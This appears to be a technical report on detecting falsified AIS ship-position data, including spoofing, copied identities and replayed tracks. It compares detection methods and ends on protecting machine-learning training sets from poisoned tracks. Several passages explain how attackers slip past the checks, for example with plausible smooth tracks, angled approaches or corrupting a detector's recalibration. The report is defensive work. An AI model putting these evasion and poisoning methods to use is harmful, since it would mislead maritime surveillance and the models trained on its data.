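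Some impossible positions are only damaged records. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that looks for GPS spoofing in AIS data and filters out several kinds of error. The tool ignores a jump in position if any coordinate is exactly zero or the message gives a seconds value above 59. It also excludes MMSIs that end in six zeros or six nines, because these are often placeholders that several ships share. Some of these numbers appear under labels such as "NATO SHIP".

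A track can also be suspiciously regular. Kessler and Zorri treat an unchanging speed as a warning sign, because no ship holds exactly the same speed over a long distance. A ship's heading also changes constantly, even on a steady course. The false voyage of HMS *Defender* and the *Evertsen* to Sevastopol was remarkably straight. A similar check would catch the Black Sea tankers that repeated identical coordinates, but Kessler and Zorri warn that someone who fakes a track more carefully can easily avoid such obvious clues.

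### Departure from a predicted path

A general speed limit can miss a false position that the particular ship could not have reached. Suppose a ship is sailing north at 12 knots, and five minutes later it reports a position 8 kilometres due east of its last one. The implied speed is 52 knots, which is below a 60-knot limit. But the ship should have moved about 1.9 kilometres north, so the reported position is 8.2 kilometres from the expected one.

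Raymaker and colleagues measured this discrepancy with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements. The filter keeps an estimate of each ship's position and velocity. When a new report arrives, it first works out where the ship should be if it has held its course and speed:

predicted position = last estimated position + velocity × elapsed time

The software then measures the distance e between the predicted and reported positions, and records a violation if e is more than 5 kilometres. Finally, the filter corrects its estimate:

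new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction)

K is a weight that depends on how noisy the reports are and how unpredictably the ship moves. The researchers chose settings that allow for position errors of roughly a kilometre. They restart the filter after any gap of more than seven minutes, because the prediction soon becomes unreliable without new data. More than 92 per cent of the gaps in their data were shorter than seven minutes.

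They chose a 5-kilometre limit because errors from ordinary causes, such as satellite signals reflecting off the coast, reach only a few hundred metres. In the raw data, 98.5 per cent of deviations were below that limit, but 36 per cent of vessels had at least one deviation above it. After they removed points on land and speeds above 60 knots, only 0.3 per cent of the remaining deviations were above the limit.

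The correction step makes the estimate follow whatever the ship reports, so false positions that change smoothly stay close to the prediction. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss interference that stays within plausible bounds.

Ships that report truthfully also turn, which makes a straight-line prediction less accurate. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) combines a model of straight motion with a model of steady turning, weighting each by how well it fits the ship's recent movements. The paper applies this method to 966 million messages from Korean waters in November and December 2024.

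### One identity in two places

If software joins every report with the same MMSI into one track, two ships that share a number look like one ship jumping back and forth. Park, Cho and Son avoid this by first sorting the reports into pieces in which neighbouring reports are at most 3.6 kilometres and 15 minutes apart. If two pieces overlap in time, and each contains at least 20 reports over at least five minutes, the same identity was in two places at once, even though each piece may look normal by itself.

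Many of these cases are innocent. An owner may have installed a used transponder without changing its number, or someone may have mistyped it. If the name, call sign or flag sent with a number keeps changing, more than one ship is probably using it. Kessler and Zorri suggest that software could also check whether the number has been assigned at all, or whether its owner is transmitting from the other side of the world.

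None of this necessarily identifies the impostor. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships using the MMSIs of sanctioned vessels, but it was unclear whether a sanctioned ship was hiding or another ship was impersonating it. Looking for one MMSI in two places also misses the "handshakes" reported off the British Isles, in which two ships swap identities, because each MMSI still appears in only one place.

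### The radio time slots

Ships share the AIS radio channels by taking turns. Each channel has 2,250 time slots a minute, and a transponder chooses free slots and announces which it will use next. Louart, Szkolnik and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of AIS messages falsifications and spoofing*, check whether each ship's messages follow the protocol's rules. If a message arrives in a slot the ship had not announced, a second transmitter may be using its identity.

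This check needs a receiver that records exactly when each message arrived, and a merged commercial feed may not preserve those times. The position report gives only the second within the minute, and Winkel and colleagues found that their provider's timestamp did not reliably help detect spoofing. A coast guard with its own receivers is therefore better able to use the check than an agency that buys all its data.

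The slot rules reveal little about a ship that reports false positions under its own identity, because a normal transponder keeps to its slots whatever position it receives. The same is true of an honest ship whose GPS receiver has accepted a counterfeit signal. The check is better suited to finding radio transmissions that use another ship's identity or an invented one. Records injected into a provider's feed never occupied a radio slot, but they can contain other technical signs of forgery, as the false naval tracks did.

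A replayed voyage is harder to catch because the route is real. Kessler and Zorri point out that checking such a route, even in real time, would help little. They suggest searching the historical record for an exact duplicate, which takes much more computing than comparing two reports.

### Agreement with nearby ships

If one ship's reported position jumps across the map, its receiver may be broken or its crew may be falsifying the position. If dozens of unrelated ships' positions jump at the same time, the most likely cause is GPS interference. Raymaker and colleagues used this reasoning to measure GPS spoofing worldwide, starting from the speed, land and path checks.

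They first grouped the violations into episodes, so that a single bad report would not count. An episode begins when at least 70 per cent of a ship's points in a 30-minute window violate a check, and ends after two hours without a violation.

Next, they drew a line on the map for each episode, from the ship's last normal position before it to its first normal position after it. Places where lines from different ships cross may indicate a common source of interference. They then used a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN to look for places with at least five crossings within 50 kilometres.

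The 50-kilometre radius comes from the range of a radio transmitter on the ground, which the curve of the Earth limits to about

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in metres of the transmitter and the ship's antenna. A transmitter 10 to 100 metres up and an antenna 10 to 30 metres up give a range of 26 to 64 kilometres. Finally, the researchers dropped ships whose episodes never coincided with anyone else's, and merged clusters that kept recurring in the same place.

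They applied this method to more than 367,000 vessels in the Spire feed and found 17,936 episodes involving 2,663 vessels, about 0.7 per cent of the total. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The episodes formed 31 persistent hotspots, which they graded by the strength of the evidence for GPS spoofing.

| Grade | Hotspots | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | A distinctive pattern and outside reports | Black Sea, Red Sea, Strait of Hormuz |
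| Newly identified | 9 | A distinctive pattern only | Gulf of Mexico, Canary Islands, Baltic |
| Suggestive | 9 | Shared but less distinctive anomalies | Chinese and Russian rivers, Adriatic |

At least 22 hotspots therefore show strong evidence of spoofing. One of the most convincing cases is in the Red Sea. In January 2025, the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other ships near Port Sudan suddenly appeared on false straight courses. The latitude of these courses matched, to the fifth decimal place, the latitude of the false track that the *MSC Antonia* broadcast before it ran aground in May.

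### How far to trust the hotspots

Nobody has a record of when and where ships' GPS was spoofed, so Raymaker and colleagues could not calculate how many events they missed or wrongly flagged. They relied on indirect tests instead.

The researchers ran the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of vessels in every port. Hamburg had the highest rate, at 0.8 per cent (11 of 1,373 vessels), which the researchers traced to ships that shared an MMSI.

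They also varied the settings. All 31 hotspots remained when they set the path limit anywhere between 2 and 10 kilometres, although the number of episodes ranged from 19,401 to 14,571. Raising the share of violations needed to start an episode from 70 to 90 per cent left only 17 hotspots. Except under the two most extreme settings, every hotspot that disappeared had 12 or fewer vessels. This shows that the main results are stable, but not that they are correct. The loss of small hotspots also means that cross-ship checks work worst in quiet waters, where a few false tracks can do the most damage to an anomaly detector.

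The ships in a typical hotspot came from 30 flag states and were of five types, which makes a coordinated deception by their crews unlikely. Comparing flags and ship types matters because some crews do coordinate. Software that only counts ships could misclassify the dozen Russian oil tankers that falsified their positions in the Black Sea in 2026 as victims of regional interference.

The Gulf of Mexico hotspot is more doubtful than its grade suggests. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 vessels there appeared to jump north–south or east–west at the same time, some of them across thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues consider the uniform directions a sign of spoofing, and they found the same event in NOAA's public data. But Winkel and colleagues discard jumps of this shape, because an error in decoding one coordinate also shifts a ship's apparent position directly north–south or east–west.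 Random errors are improbable because the event appears in both feeds, but a fault in shared equipment or software remains possible. Raymaker and colleagues do not list decoding errors among the alternatives they excluded.

The Baltic hotspots, however, may deserve a higher grade. One lies near Kaliningrad, where Winkel and colleagues saw frequent events a year later and cited field observations of interference.

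### The ship that lies alone

Raymaker and colleagues designed their method to find interference across a region, so it excludes any ship whose anomalies are not shared by other ships. That is sensible for measuring GPS spoofing, but sanctions officers are often looking for the ships it excludes.

The sanctioned tanker *Hyperion*, for example, was carrying Russian oil to China while its AIS showed circles of positions on land near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route had no such anomalies, which suggests that the *Hyperion* was falsifying its own position. By comparing the ships with anomalies against sanctions lists, the researchers identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their positions. The lower figure is more persuasive, because the upper one counts every sanctioned ship with at least one violation, and more than a third of all vessels had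 one.

The *Hyperion*'s false positions were easy to spot because they put a tanker on land. If it had reported waiting at an ordinary anchorage, the early checks might have found nothing either. They could have caught the switch to false positions if it produced a sudden jump, but not the hours of plausible waiting that followed. A model trained on those hours would learn to treat the voyage as normal.

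Sanctioned ships have a reason to broadcast plausible false positions instead of switching off their transponders. Raymaker and colleagues explain that insurers and ports treat a switched-off transponder as a warning sign, and that the tankers still need insurance and somewhere to dock. People in the port can see the ship, so the false positions are meant to deceive those who track it remotely. A model that learns from a global feed can't see the ship directly either.

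### Two other ways to compare ships

SeaSpoofFinder looks for pairs of ships instead of large clusters. Winkel and colleagues collected AIS reports from shore stations around the world between mid-December 2025 and mid-February 2026. After removing likely errors, they kept a jump in a ship's reported position only if another ship had made a matching one. The two ships typically had to be within about 10 kilometres of each other at one end of the jump and within about 10 metres at the other. This pattern is consistent with nearby ships picking up the same counterfeit signal and computing almost the same false position.

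The tool found repeated events around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, Haifa and the Black Sea, and one episode among boats that were probably on the river in Moscow. In several places, ships appeared to sail in circles. Winkel and colleagues noticed that apparent spoofing produced smooth circles shared by several ships, while ships that were probably fishing or manoeuvring each made their own uneven circles. They say some spoofers may choose patterns that resemble ordinary ship movements.

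They also looked for a feed with as little filtering as possible, because some providers remove implausible positions before selling their data. A model developer should want the same, since a provider that deletes the jump at the start of a false voyage leaves only the believable part.

Park, Cho and Son remove communication errors before they compare ships. One common error is a stale message, an old report that the system sends again with a new time. In their example, the position of a ship moving at 7.1 metres a second was repeated 57 seconds later, when the ship had sailed about 400 metres, so it seemed to jump backwards. They delete a repeated report only if its position, speed and course are identical and the ship is supposedly moving. They keep repeated reports from slow or stationary ships because a frozen position may be a sign of interference. Raymaker and colleagues, by contrast,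 discard any vessel that stays within half a kilometre, which could remove a ship that broadcasts one false position throughout.

The Korean method also looks for GPS jamming, which blocks the satellite signal and can stop a ship's position reports. It marks a gap between reports as unusual if the gap lasts at least a minute and more than three times the ship's normal reporting interval. About 65 per cent of vessels had such a gap, so a single gap is weak evidence of jamming. But on 26 December 2024, five ships south-west of Jeju Island stopped reporting for the same 16 minutes, while receivers still picked up 356 others within about 150 kilometres.

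The anomalies counted as an event only if they were close together in space and time, involved several ships and affected at least 60 per cent of the vessels in the area. Park, Cho and Son found 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 consistent with jamming. The evidence for an event can be weak. In their main example of spoofing, two of three nearby ships kept jumping by about 200 metres within a second, which implies a speed of more than 380 knots. The South Korean military had announced GPS jamming in the region that November, but the researchers could not match individual events to confirmed incidents. They cite a review of 44 studies of AIS anomaly detection, none of which could do this either.

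### Catching false data as it arrives

An earlier paper, *Countering Real-Time Stream Poisoning* (2018), by researchers at the Greek institute Demokritos and the ship-tracking company MarineTraffic, proposed an architecture for detecting spoofing in live AIS data. It used "stream poisoning" in the broad sense that Pole Star Global later adopted. According to the paper, falsification makes a vessel appear "to behave legitimately", and traditional methods could not keep up with the volume and speed of the reports.

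A survey of the field by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Maritime Cybersecurity*, classes the architecture as experimental. A revised and expanded version of the paper, *Real-time maritime anomaly detection*, turned to ships that deliberately switch off their AIS.

Checks that protect a training set can be slower than checks used to stop a ship. Kessler and Zorri observe that a false track need not be perfect, because it may have served its purpose before anyone examines it closely. To poison a model, however, the track has to remain undetected in the archive until the next retraining. Defenders may therefore have months to run checks, such as the search for replayed voyages, that would be too slow for live traffic.

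Kessler and Zorri also propose training AI to tell real tracks from false ones, but warn that flawed data could poison such a model too. Fixed limits are safer in this respect, as long as nobody keeps adjusting them to fit recent traffic.

### What the checks catch, and what sets them off

How well the checks work depends mainly on whether the falsification leaves a contradiction somewhere in the AIS data.

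| Falsification | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GPS spoofing that moves many ships several kilometres | Cross-ship checks usually find it, except in quiet waters |
| One ship that reports impossible positions | Speed, land and path checks flag it, but cross-ship methods then set it aside |
| A copied identity while the real ship is still broadcasting | The duplicate check finds it, and the slot check may do so too |
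| Two neighbouring ships that swap identities | Usually missed, because neither track jumps |
| A replay of an old voyage | Missed unless someone searches the archive |
| Invented records in a provider's feed | Missed if the track is plausible, unless technical details give it away |
| A false wait at an ordinary anchorage | Mostly missed, apart from a possible jump or gap when it begins |
| A false ship type on a true track | Missed, because these checks don't test the declared type |

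To settle most of the missed cases, a defender needs evidence from outside the ship's own messages, such as a satellite image or the transmitter's radio fingerprint. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) uses radio fingerprints to reject false identities.

The checks also flag a lot of honest traffic. In the Korean data, stale messages affected 12,709 of 37,460 vessels. Even after Park, Cho and Son removed those and the duplicate identities, about a million reports still showed impossible movement. 76 vessels accounted for 86 per cent of them, and only 424 reports were included in the 48 spoofing events. The researchers attribute those 76 vessels' persistent anomalies to faulty sensors. That is probably right for most of them, but a ship that regularly falsified its position could be classified the same way.

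Agreement between ships doesn't rule out false alarms either. SeaSpoofFinder flagged many events around Amsterdam, seemingly in a daily pattern, including ships that appeared to jump as far as Africa. Winkel and colleagues suspect a data error that resets a ship's position to the port it left. When this happened to a single ship off Fort Lauderdale, Florida, the second stage removed the resulting false alarm. But if several ships from the same port have this error, their reports seem to confirm one another, so the researchers recommend that a person review the results.

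With this many false alarms, a developer can't delete every vessel that fails a check. In the Spire feed, the 5-kilometre path limit alone would remove more than a third of the ships.

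## Checking reports against satellites, radio signals and the transmitter itself

Satellite images and the distinctive electrical characteristics of a ship's transmitter can expose a false track that looks consistent in the AIS data, because the crew can't change either by entering false data into the transponder. But this evidence covers far less of the sea than AIS does.

### Matching reports to satellite images

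A satellite records a scene at one moment, and few ships send a position report at exactly that moment. Software therefore has to estimate where each ship was. If a ship reported position p₁ at time t₁ before the image and p₂ at time t₂ after it, the simplest estimate for the time t of the image lies on a straight line between them:

p(t) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a tanker reports its position at 10:00, and again at 10:10 from 4 kilometres further north. In an image taken at 10:03, it should appear 1.2 kilometres north of its first position. The longer the gap between reports, the less reliable this estimate becomes, because the ship may have turned or changed speed.

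SAR images contain a further error. The radar uses the Doppler shift of an echo to place an object along the satellite's path, but a ship's own motion also changes that shift. The ship therefore appears in the wrong place by roughly

distance to the ship × ship's speed towards the satellite ÷ satellite's speed

The error is about 530 metres when a satellite travelling at 7.5 kilometres a second is 800 kilometres from a ship that is approaching it at 5 metres a second. Software can correct this if it has the ship's course and speed, but it usually takes both from AIS.

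Position alone may not separate ships that are close together, so Li (2025) also compared their size and course. The images came from two Chinese satellites, Gaofen-6 for photographs and Gaofen-3B for SAR. Li trained a detector to draw a box aligned with each hull, which gives the ship's length, width and direction. Software then gave every pairing of a ship and an AIS report a mismatch score that combined the differences in position, size and course.

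An optimisation algorithm chose the set of pairings with the lowest total mismatch score. This can give a different answer from taking the best match first. Suppose ship A has a mismatch score of 1 with report 1 and 2 with report 2, while ship B scores 2 with report 1 and 6 with report 2. Taking the best match first pairs A with report 1, which leaves B with report 2, for a total of 7. The algorithm would instead pair A with report 2 and B with report 1, for a total of 4.

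With Li's method, 91.74 per cent of pairings were correct for photographs and 91.33 per cent for SAR (the association accuracy), so about one in 12 was wrong. The method could pair 96.03 per cent of ships in photographs but only 74.24 per cent in SAR (the association rate).

It would be a mistake to treat the other quarter of the ships in the SAR images as smugglers. A ship may have no matching report for many innocent reasons:

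- It may be a small boat or a warship that doesn't have to broadcast.
- It may broadcast too seldom. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, found that 91 per cent of pleasure craft and 75 per cent of fishing vessels in American data used Class B transponders, which report less often than the Class A sets on almost all cargo ships.
- Its equipment may have failed, or no receiver may have picked up its signal.
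- GPS interference may have shifted its reported position.
- The software may have paired its report with another ship.

The reverse case is much stronger evidence. If a large ship reports a position in the middle of a clear image and the image shows only water there, the report is almost certainly wrong. Global Fishing Watch used this test to confirm the false naval tracks. The image still doesn't show who caused the error, because a ship whose GPS was spoofed would also be missing from its reported position.

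Size comparisons can also catch some falsifications that the AIS checks miss. If a tanker and a trawler swapped identities, an image would show a 250-metre hull where AIS reports the trawler. Size comparisons may also expose a ship that reports its true track but a false ship type, if the real and declared types differ enough in size.

It is harder to identify a tanker that falsely reports waiting at a busy anchorage. If 20 tankers report positions there and an image shows only 19, one report is probably false. But because the tankers look alike, the software may match the false report to a real tanker and leave an honest report unmatched. Images from other days could help, as the honest tankers come and go.

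Commercial providers are starting to make this kind of comparison routine. Schuler (2026) reports in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* that the ship-data company Kpler will add daily images from Airbus's SPOT satellites, which have a resolution of 1.5 metres and cover a strip 60 kilometres wide. A 250-metre tanker would be about 170 pixels long in these images, compared with 25 at the ten-metre spacing of xView3-SAR. Kpler wants to distinguish ships that manipulate their AIS from those affected by satellite-navigation interference. The companies have not disclosed the price or said when the service will be fully running.

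### Locating radio emissions from orbit

A ship that switches off its AIS usually keeps using other equipment that emits radio waves, such as its radar. Satellites in low orbit can locate these emissions by day or night and in any weather, but they record only a position, a time and some features of the signal, not the ship's name. One ship may produce several detections because it carries several transmitters.

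To identify the ship, software has to match each detection to an AIS track. Grimm and colleagues tested ways of doing this on simulated detections, because the companies that sell real ones don't offer them publicly. They took the tracks of cargo ships off the United States in January 2024, chose moments three to four hours apart, and shifted each ship's position by a random error that averaged about a kilometre. The time gap and the error follow the published specifications of the French company Unseenlabs.

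This gave them 17,081 detections for which they knew the right answer. In 10,903 cases only one track passed close enough to be a candidate, so the match was trivial. The main test used 4,942 harder cases, each with two to nine candidates.

The method was a pair hidden Markov model, a statistical tool that biologists use to align genetic sequences. It goes through a ship's AIS messages in order, and at each one it can either match the radio detection to that message or move on. The track's score is the total over all these possibilities. With only one detection to match, however, the score mostly reflected the AIS track itself, and the model tended to select long tracks and ships that barely moved.

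The researchers corrected much of this by comparing each score with that of a second model, which was identical except that it could never make a match:

s = log P(full model) − log P(model without matches)

They also tried a simple rule that needs no fitting. For each point on a candidate track, it adds the distance d from the detection to the difference in time t, after scaling both:

d/(6 km) + t/(3 hours)

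The rule selects the track with the lowest value. Suppose one ship passed 1 kilometre from the detected position, but 90 minutes before the detection. Its value is 1/6 + 1.5/3, or 0.67. A second ship was 2.5 kilometres away at the time of detection, so its value is 2.5/6, or 0.42. The rule selects the second ship, even though the first passed closer to the detected position.

| Method | Correct track chosen | Score for recognising dark vessels |
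|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41% | – |
| Nearest track, ignoring time | 63% | 0.651 |
| Markov model, corrected for track length | 78% | 0.637 |
| Markov model compared with the no-match model | 86% | 0.852 |
| Nearest track, counting time | 90% | 0.904 |

For the last column, Grimm and colleagues hid the tracks of a fifth of the vessels to imitate dark vessels, which do not broadcast. The score is the chance that a detection from a broadcasting ship fits its best track better than a detection from a dark vessel fits its own, so guessing would score 0.5. These figures exclude the 70 per cent of dark-vessel detections that were easy to recognise because they had no track nearby.

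The simple rule performed better in both tests, so an agency has little reason to start with the more complicated model. Both methods would probably do worse on real data, because the simulated satellites never missed a ship or raised a false alarm, and the researchers had removed tracks with implausible speeds and split the rest at long gaps.

They also didn't test falsified tracks. If a tanker broadcasts a position hundreds of miles from its real one, satellites should detect an unexplained ship at the real position and nothing at the false one. The lack of a detection is weak evidence unless the provider knows how often its satellites miss ships. An accuracy of one kilometre is enough to expose a discrepancy that large, but not to tell neighbouring tankers apart at an anchorage.

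### Recognising the transmitter

Even transponders of the same model have slight differences in their oscillators and amplifiers, which leave a distinct fingerprint on every message. A crew can't remove it by entering another MMSI. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* describes a detector that uses this fingerprint. Its developers tested it at the Bosphorus over 13 days in September 2026, with one fixed antenna and an inexpensive USB radio receiver.

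The researchers enrolled 35 vessels by training a neural network to tell their signals apart. They gave the network only the middle of each message, which doesn't contain the MMSI. They then stopped training the network and used it to convert each new message into a list of numbers. Software measured how far this list was from the lists for the ten most similar enrolled messages.

The next step was to decide whether that distance was unusual. Let p be the share of known genuine messages, held back from training, that lay even further away. The software keeps a running total g and updates it with each message:

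new g = max(0, old g + ln(0.095/p))

An ordinary message with p = 0.5 lowers the total by 1.66, though never below zero. An unusual one with p = 0.01 raises it by 2.25. The alarm threshold averaged about 37, so 17 of these unusual messages in a row would trigger an alarm. A ship under way sends that many in roughly 30 seconds to three minutes. Accumulating evidence matters because single messages were much less reliable in tests at least ten days after enrolment.

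The detector can run two tests. The first compares a signal with all the enrolled vessels to check whether it comes from an unknown transmitter. The second compares it only with the ship whose MMSI it carries, to check whether that ship sent it. If one enrolled ship uses another's MMSI, the first test is no better than chance, because the transmitter is already enrolled.

| Who is transmitting | Test | Detected | False alarms |
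|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown vessel | Unknown transmitter | 88.8% | 5.3% |
| An enrolled vessel under another's identity, chosen at random | Claimed identity | 98.4% | 4.9% |
| An enrolled vessel under the identity of the ship it most resembles | Claimed identity | 93.5% | 4.9% |
| An unknown vessel under the identity of the ship it most resembles | Claimed identity | 58.0% | 4.9% |

The unknown-transmitter test works better in the hardest case because its result does not depend on the claimed identity. The researchers recommend running both tests but did not measure them together. The combination would probably catch more impostors but raise more false alarms. An attacker would also need the network and its enrolment data to choose the most similar ship in advance.

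The researchers checked whether the network was recognising hardware, since a message's position and course can also identify a ship. They retrained it on the end of each message, which contains neither. The retrained network was only slightly worse at rejecting unknown vessels than one trained on a segment of the same length rich in position data, and it was slightly better at detecting borrowed identities.

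Fingerprinting would suit the "handshakes" off the British Isles if both ships were enrolled and passed within range of a suitable receiver. But if the crews exchanged the transponders themselves, the fingerprints would move with them. The method could also help settle whether the Black Sea tankers shared equipment, because one transmitter sending several ships' false positions would have the same fingerprint under each MMSI. However, some of those tankers seemed to broadcast true and false positions at once, and the researchers have not tested the method on streams that mix two transmitters.

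They also did not test against attackers who imitate another transmitter's waveform, an attack that others have demonstrated against radio fingerprints. A tanker that sends a false position through its own transponder would pass both tests.

The detector can also be poisoned. Fingerprints drift, and after ten days the original threshold produced 20.9 per cent false alarms. The researchers reset it using the first few hours of new traffic from enrolled ships, identified by their MMSIs. An impostor already using one of those numbers would count as genuine and push the threshold up, making later impostors harder to catch. They suggest relying on ships whose identity somebody has confirmed by sight or through a port authority. The same precaution makes sense at enrolment, because the labels used there also come from the MMSI.

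### Comparing appearance with movement

Close to shore, a camera can show what kind of vessel is approaching while radar measures how it moves. Software can compare the vessel's type with its movement without relying on the transponder.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested this idea on a problem in port defence. An attacker disguises an uncrewed boat as a yacht or fishing boat, and the camera classifies it as harmless. Software then checks whether a boat of that class would normally approach so fast. It measures both the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how quickly the distance to the port shrinks:

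closing rate = speed × cos(angle between its course and the direction of the port)

For recreational boats, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. A boat that heads straight for the port at 20 knots passes the speed check but fails the closing-rate check. The closing-rate check caught 94 to 95 per cent of simulated attacks of this kind at 15 and 20 knots, starting within 4 nautical miles, while the speed check caught about 12 per cent.

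An attacker can stay under both limits by approaching at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, the closing rate is only 10 knots, and the two checks together flagged just 27 per cent of these approaches. But the detour takes time. To come from 6 nautical miles to within 0.3 without exceeding the limit, the boat needs at least

(6 − 0.3)/10.9 hours, or about 31 minutes

If it turned straight towards the port for the last mile, the checks usually detected it, but the median warning was only half a minute.

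The two checks together flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches, and 12.3 per cent of those by recreational boats. The attacks combined real boats' recorded approaches with an invented final run. The test used AIS tracks in place of radar, so the results don't account for radar errors or the many small boats that don't carry AIS.

Reifschneider also placed printed patterns on the hull in digital images. The patterns hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 per cent of attempts. A defender can counter this by investigating any radar track that has no matching camera detection. None of the 420 configurations tested made the camera mistake the boat for a harmless one. That makes physical disguise the greater concern here, though the tests covered only one way of making the patterns.

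Smugglers have less need to hurry than attackers, so speed limits would be less useful for detecting illicit trade than for detecting attacks. Comparing camera images directly with what the ship declares would be more useful, since it could expose a tanker that passes through a strait while declaring itself a trawler.

False broadcasts can still affect the limits, because Reifschneider derived them from a week of AIS data with self-declared ship types. Reifschneider set each limit to flag about 5 per cent of harmless approaches. If a developer used 200 approaches to set a limit this way, it would lie just below the speeds of the ten fastest. Adding ten even faster false tracks would raise the limit to about the speed of the fastest genuine approach. Developers should therefore check the historical tracks as carefully as any other training data.

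### Signing AIS messages

The checks so far are ways to infer who sent a message, but a digital signature would prove it. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If someone changes the message, the signature no longer matches it.

*Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes an on-air trial of signed messages by British and Irish lighthouse authorities in September 2024, next to the busy port of Felixstowe. From a shore laboratory, they broadcast a virtual north cardinal mark, a navigation mark that appears only on ships' displays and means ships should pass to its north. A second message carried the signature and time of the first. Signing the time along with the message stops anyone from replaying it later.

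The researchers then simulated an attack by sending an unsigned message that reported the mark as a south cardinal. The test ship's ordinary display showed the wrong mark, while a laptop running their verification software rejected the message and kept the genuine one.

The signatures travelled over the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a successor to AIS that keeps the existing AIS channels and adds faster ones. Older AIS sets can still read the original message but don't receive the signature. The signatures need the extra capacity because each takes 512 bits, about three times as many as an ordinary position report. An earlier version of the system sent signatures over the AIS channels, which would have overloaded them if every ship had taken part. In 2020 Kessler proposed attaching a shorter signature to the AIS message itself. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025) objects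 that this breaks the AIS standard and relies on keys too small to be secure.

The same paper proposes a cheaper method, called TESLA, for busy areas where shore stations send many messages. The station attaches a short tag computed with a secret key and publishes the key a little later. Receivers store the message until then and check the tag. Each key comes from the next one through a one-way function F:

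Kᵢ = F(Kᵢ₊₁)

Receivers can therefore confirm that a newly published key belongs to the series, but can't work out the next one. They also need a reliable clock, so they can reject messages tagged with a key that is already public. Ships usually get the time from satellite navigation, so GPS spoofing could defeat the scheme. The scheme also does little for surveillance, which depends on messages from ships rather than from shore.

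Managing keys may be harder than the cryptography. Someone trustworthy has to link each public key to a ship, across many national authorities, and warn everyone when a private key is stolen. Ships with poor connections may receive that warning late. Marine equipment stays in service for decades, so the paper recommends that it support, from the start, signatures that would withstand a future quantum computer. These signatures generally take up more space on the radio channel.

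Standards are well advanced for VDES but less so for signatures. According to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session* (2025), delegates at the UN's shipping agency agreed on draft rules that would let ships meet the AIS requirement by carrying VDES instead. ICHCA (2026), a cargo-handling association, reports that the agency's safety committee has since adopted a resolution to introduce the system, and that the rules should take effect on 1 January 2028. The committee also adopted performance standards for shipboard sets, according to Bureau Veritas' *Class & statutory*.

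ICHCA expects VDES to reduce the risk of AIS spoofing, but as well as installing the radio, ships have to sign their messages and receivers have to check the signatures. *Report on the Seminar on VDES* (2025), from IALA, the international organisation for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, describes authentication as something VDES can provide. IALA's *Guidelines* include one on VDES authentication, dated June 2025. The lighthouse researchers, who expected that guideline to draw on their method, say the guideline treats virtual navigation marks as a primary use. The whole merchant fleet therefore probably won't be sending signed position reports until well after 2028.

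Even then, a signature would prove only that the holder of a particular key sent the message. The crew of a sanctioned tanker could sign a false position with the ship's valid key, and so could an honest crew misled by GPS spoofing. Two crews swapping identities might also swap keys, and a state that issues keys could give one to a ship under a false name.

Signatures would be much more effective against people who impersonate other ships or inject records into a provider's feed, since they wouldn't have the right keys. This depends on the provider keeping the signatures with its data and on most ships using them. While honest ships still carry older transmitters, a missing signature is weak evidence of deception.

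### Coverage, delay and cost

| Method | Where it works | Typical delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where a satellite takes a picture; photographs need daylight and clear skies | Up to a day with daily images, longer elsewhere | Images, and analysts to review doubtful matches |
| Radio location from orbit | Up to 300,000 square kilometres per satellite pass | About three hours between passes | Commercial data |
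| Transmitter fingerprints | Within range of a receiver that records raw signals | Minutes, once a ship is enrolled | Cheap receivers, but enrolment and regular recalibration |
| Camera and radar | Near a shore station | Minutes | Both sensors, and limits set for local traffic |
| Signed AIS | Ships with VDES and a valid key | Seconds | New radios and an international system for keys |

A single radio-location pass can cover about 80 times as much sea as a photograph 60 kilometres square (3,600 square kilometres), but its results are much rougher. An agency could use radio detections to decide where to order an image. These two methods are also the only ones in the table that work far from shore against a tanker that reports a false position under its own name.

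A team preparing training data can look through satellite images taken months ago, as long as one covers the right place and time. The main limit is how many tracks the team has the resources to check.

The number of tracks to check is smallest in quiet waters, which are also the most exposed to poisoning. In the earlier example of an area with 60 honest tanker tracks a quarter, an attacker needed 12 false ones, so the team would have to check 72 tracks, compared with 7,200 in the busy area. Matching is also easier in quiet waters, because when an image shows only two or three ships, there is little doubt about which report belongs to which ship.

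## Building a training set from data that may be false

No set of checks catches every false report, so developers have to assume that some of their training data is still false and limit the harm it can do. They record where the data came from, quarantine new data, remove or discount reports that failed the earlier checks, confirm a sample of the rest, set aside a small trusted collection, and freeze the result.

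Most of these steps appear in *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers AI in general, so some of its advice needs adjusting for ships. In a 2026 primer published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz reviews many of the same defences and is less confident in them. Hershkovitz concludes that no single defence reliably prevents poisoning, but that keeping bad data out works better than repairing a model afterwards.

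### Recording where the data came from

For an AIS report, provenance covers its provider, the receiver that picked up the signal, the time of reception and every later change, including who or what assigned the label. The NSA recommends an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones, with cryptographic signatures to make tampering detectable.

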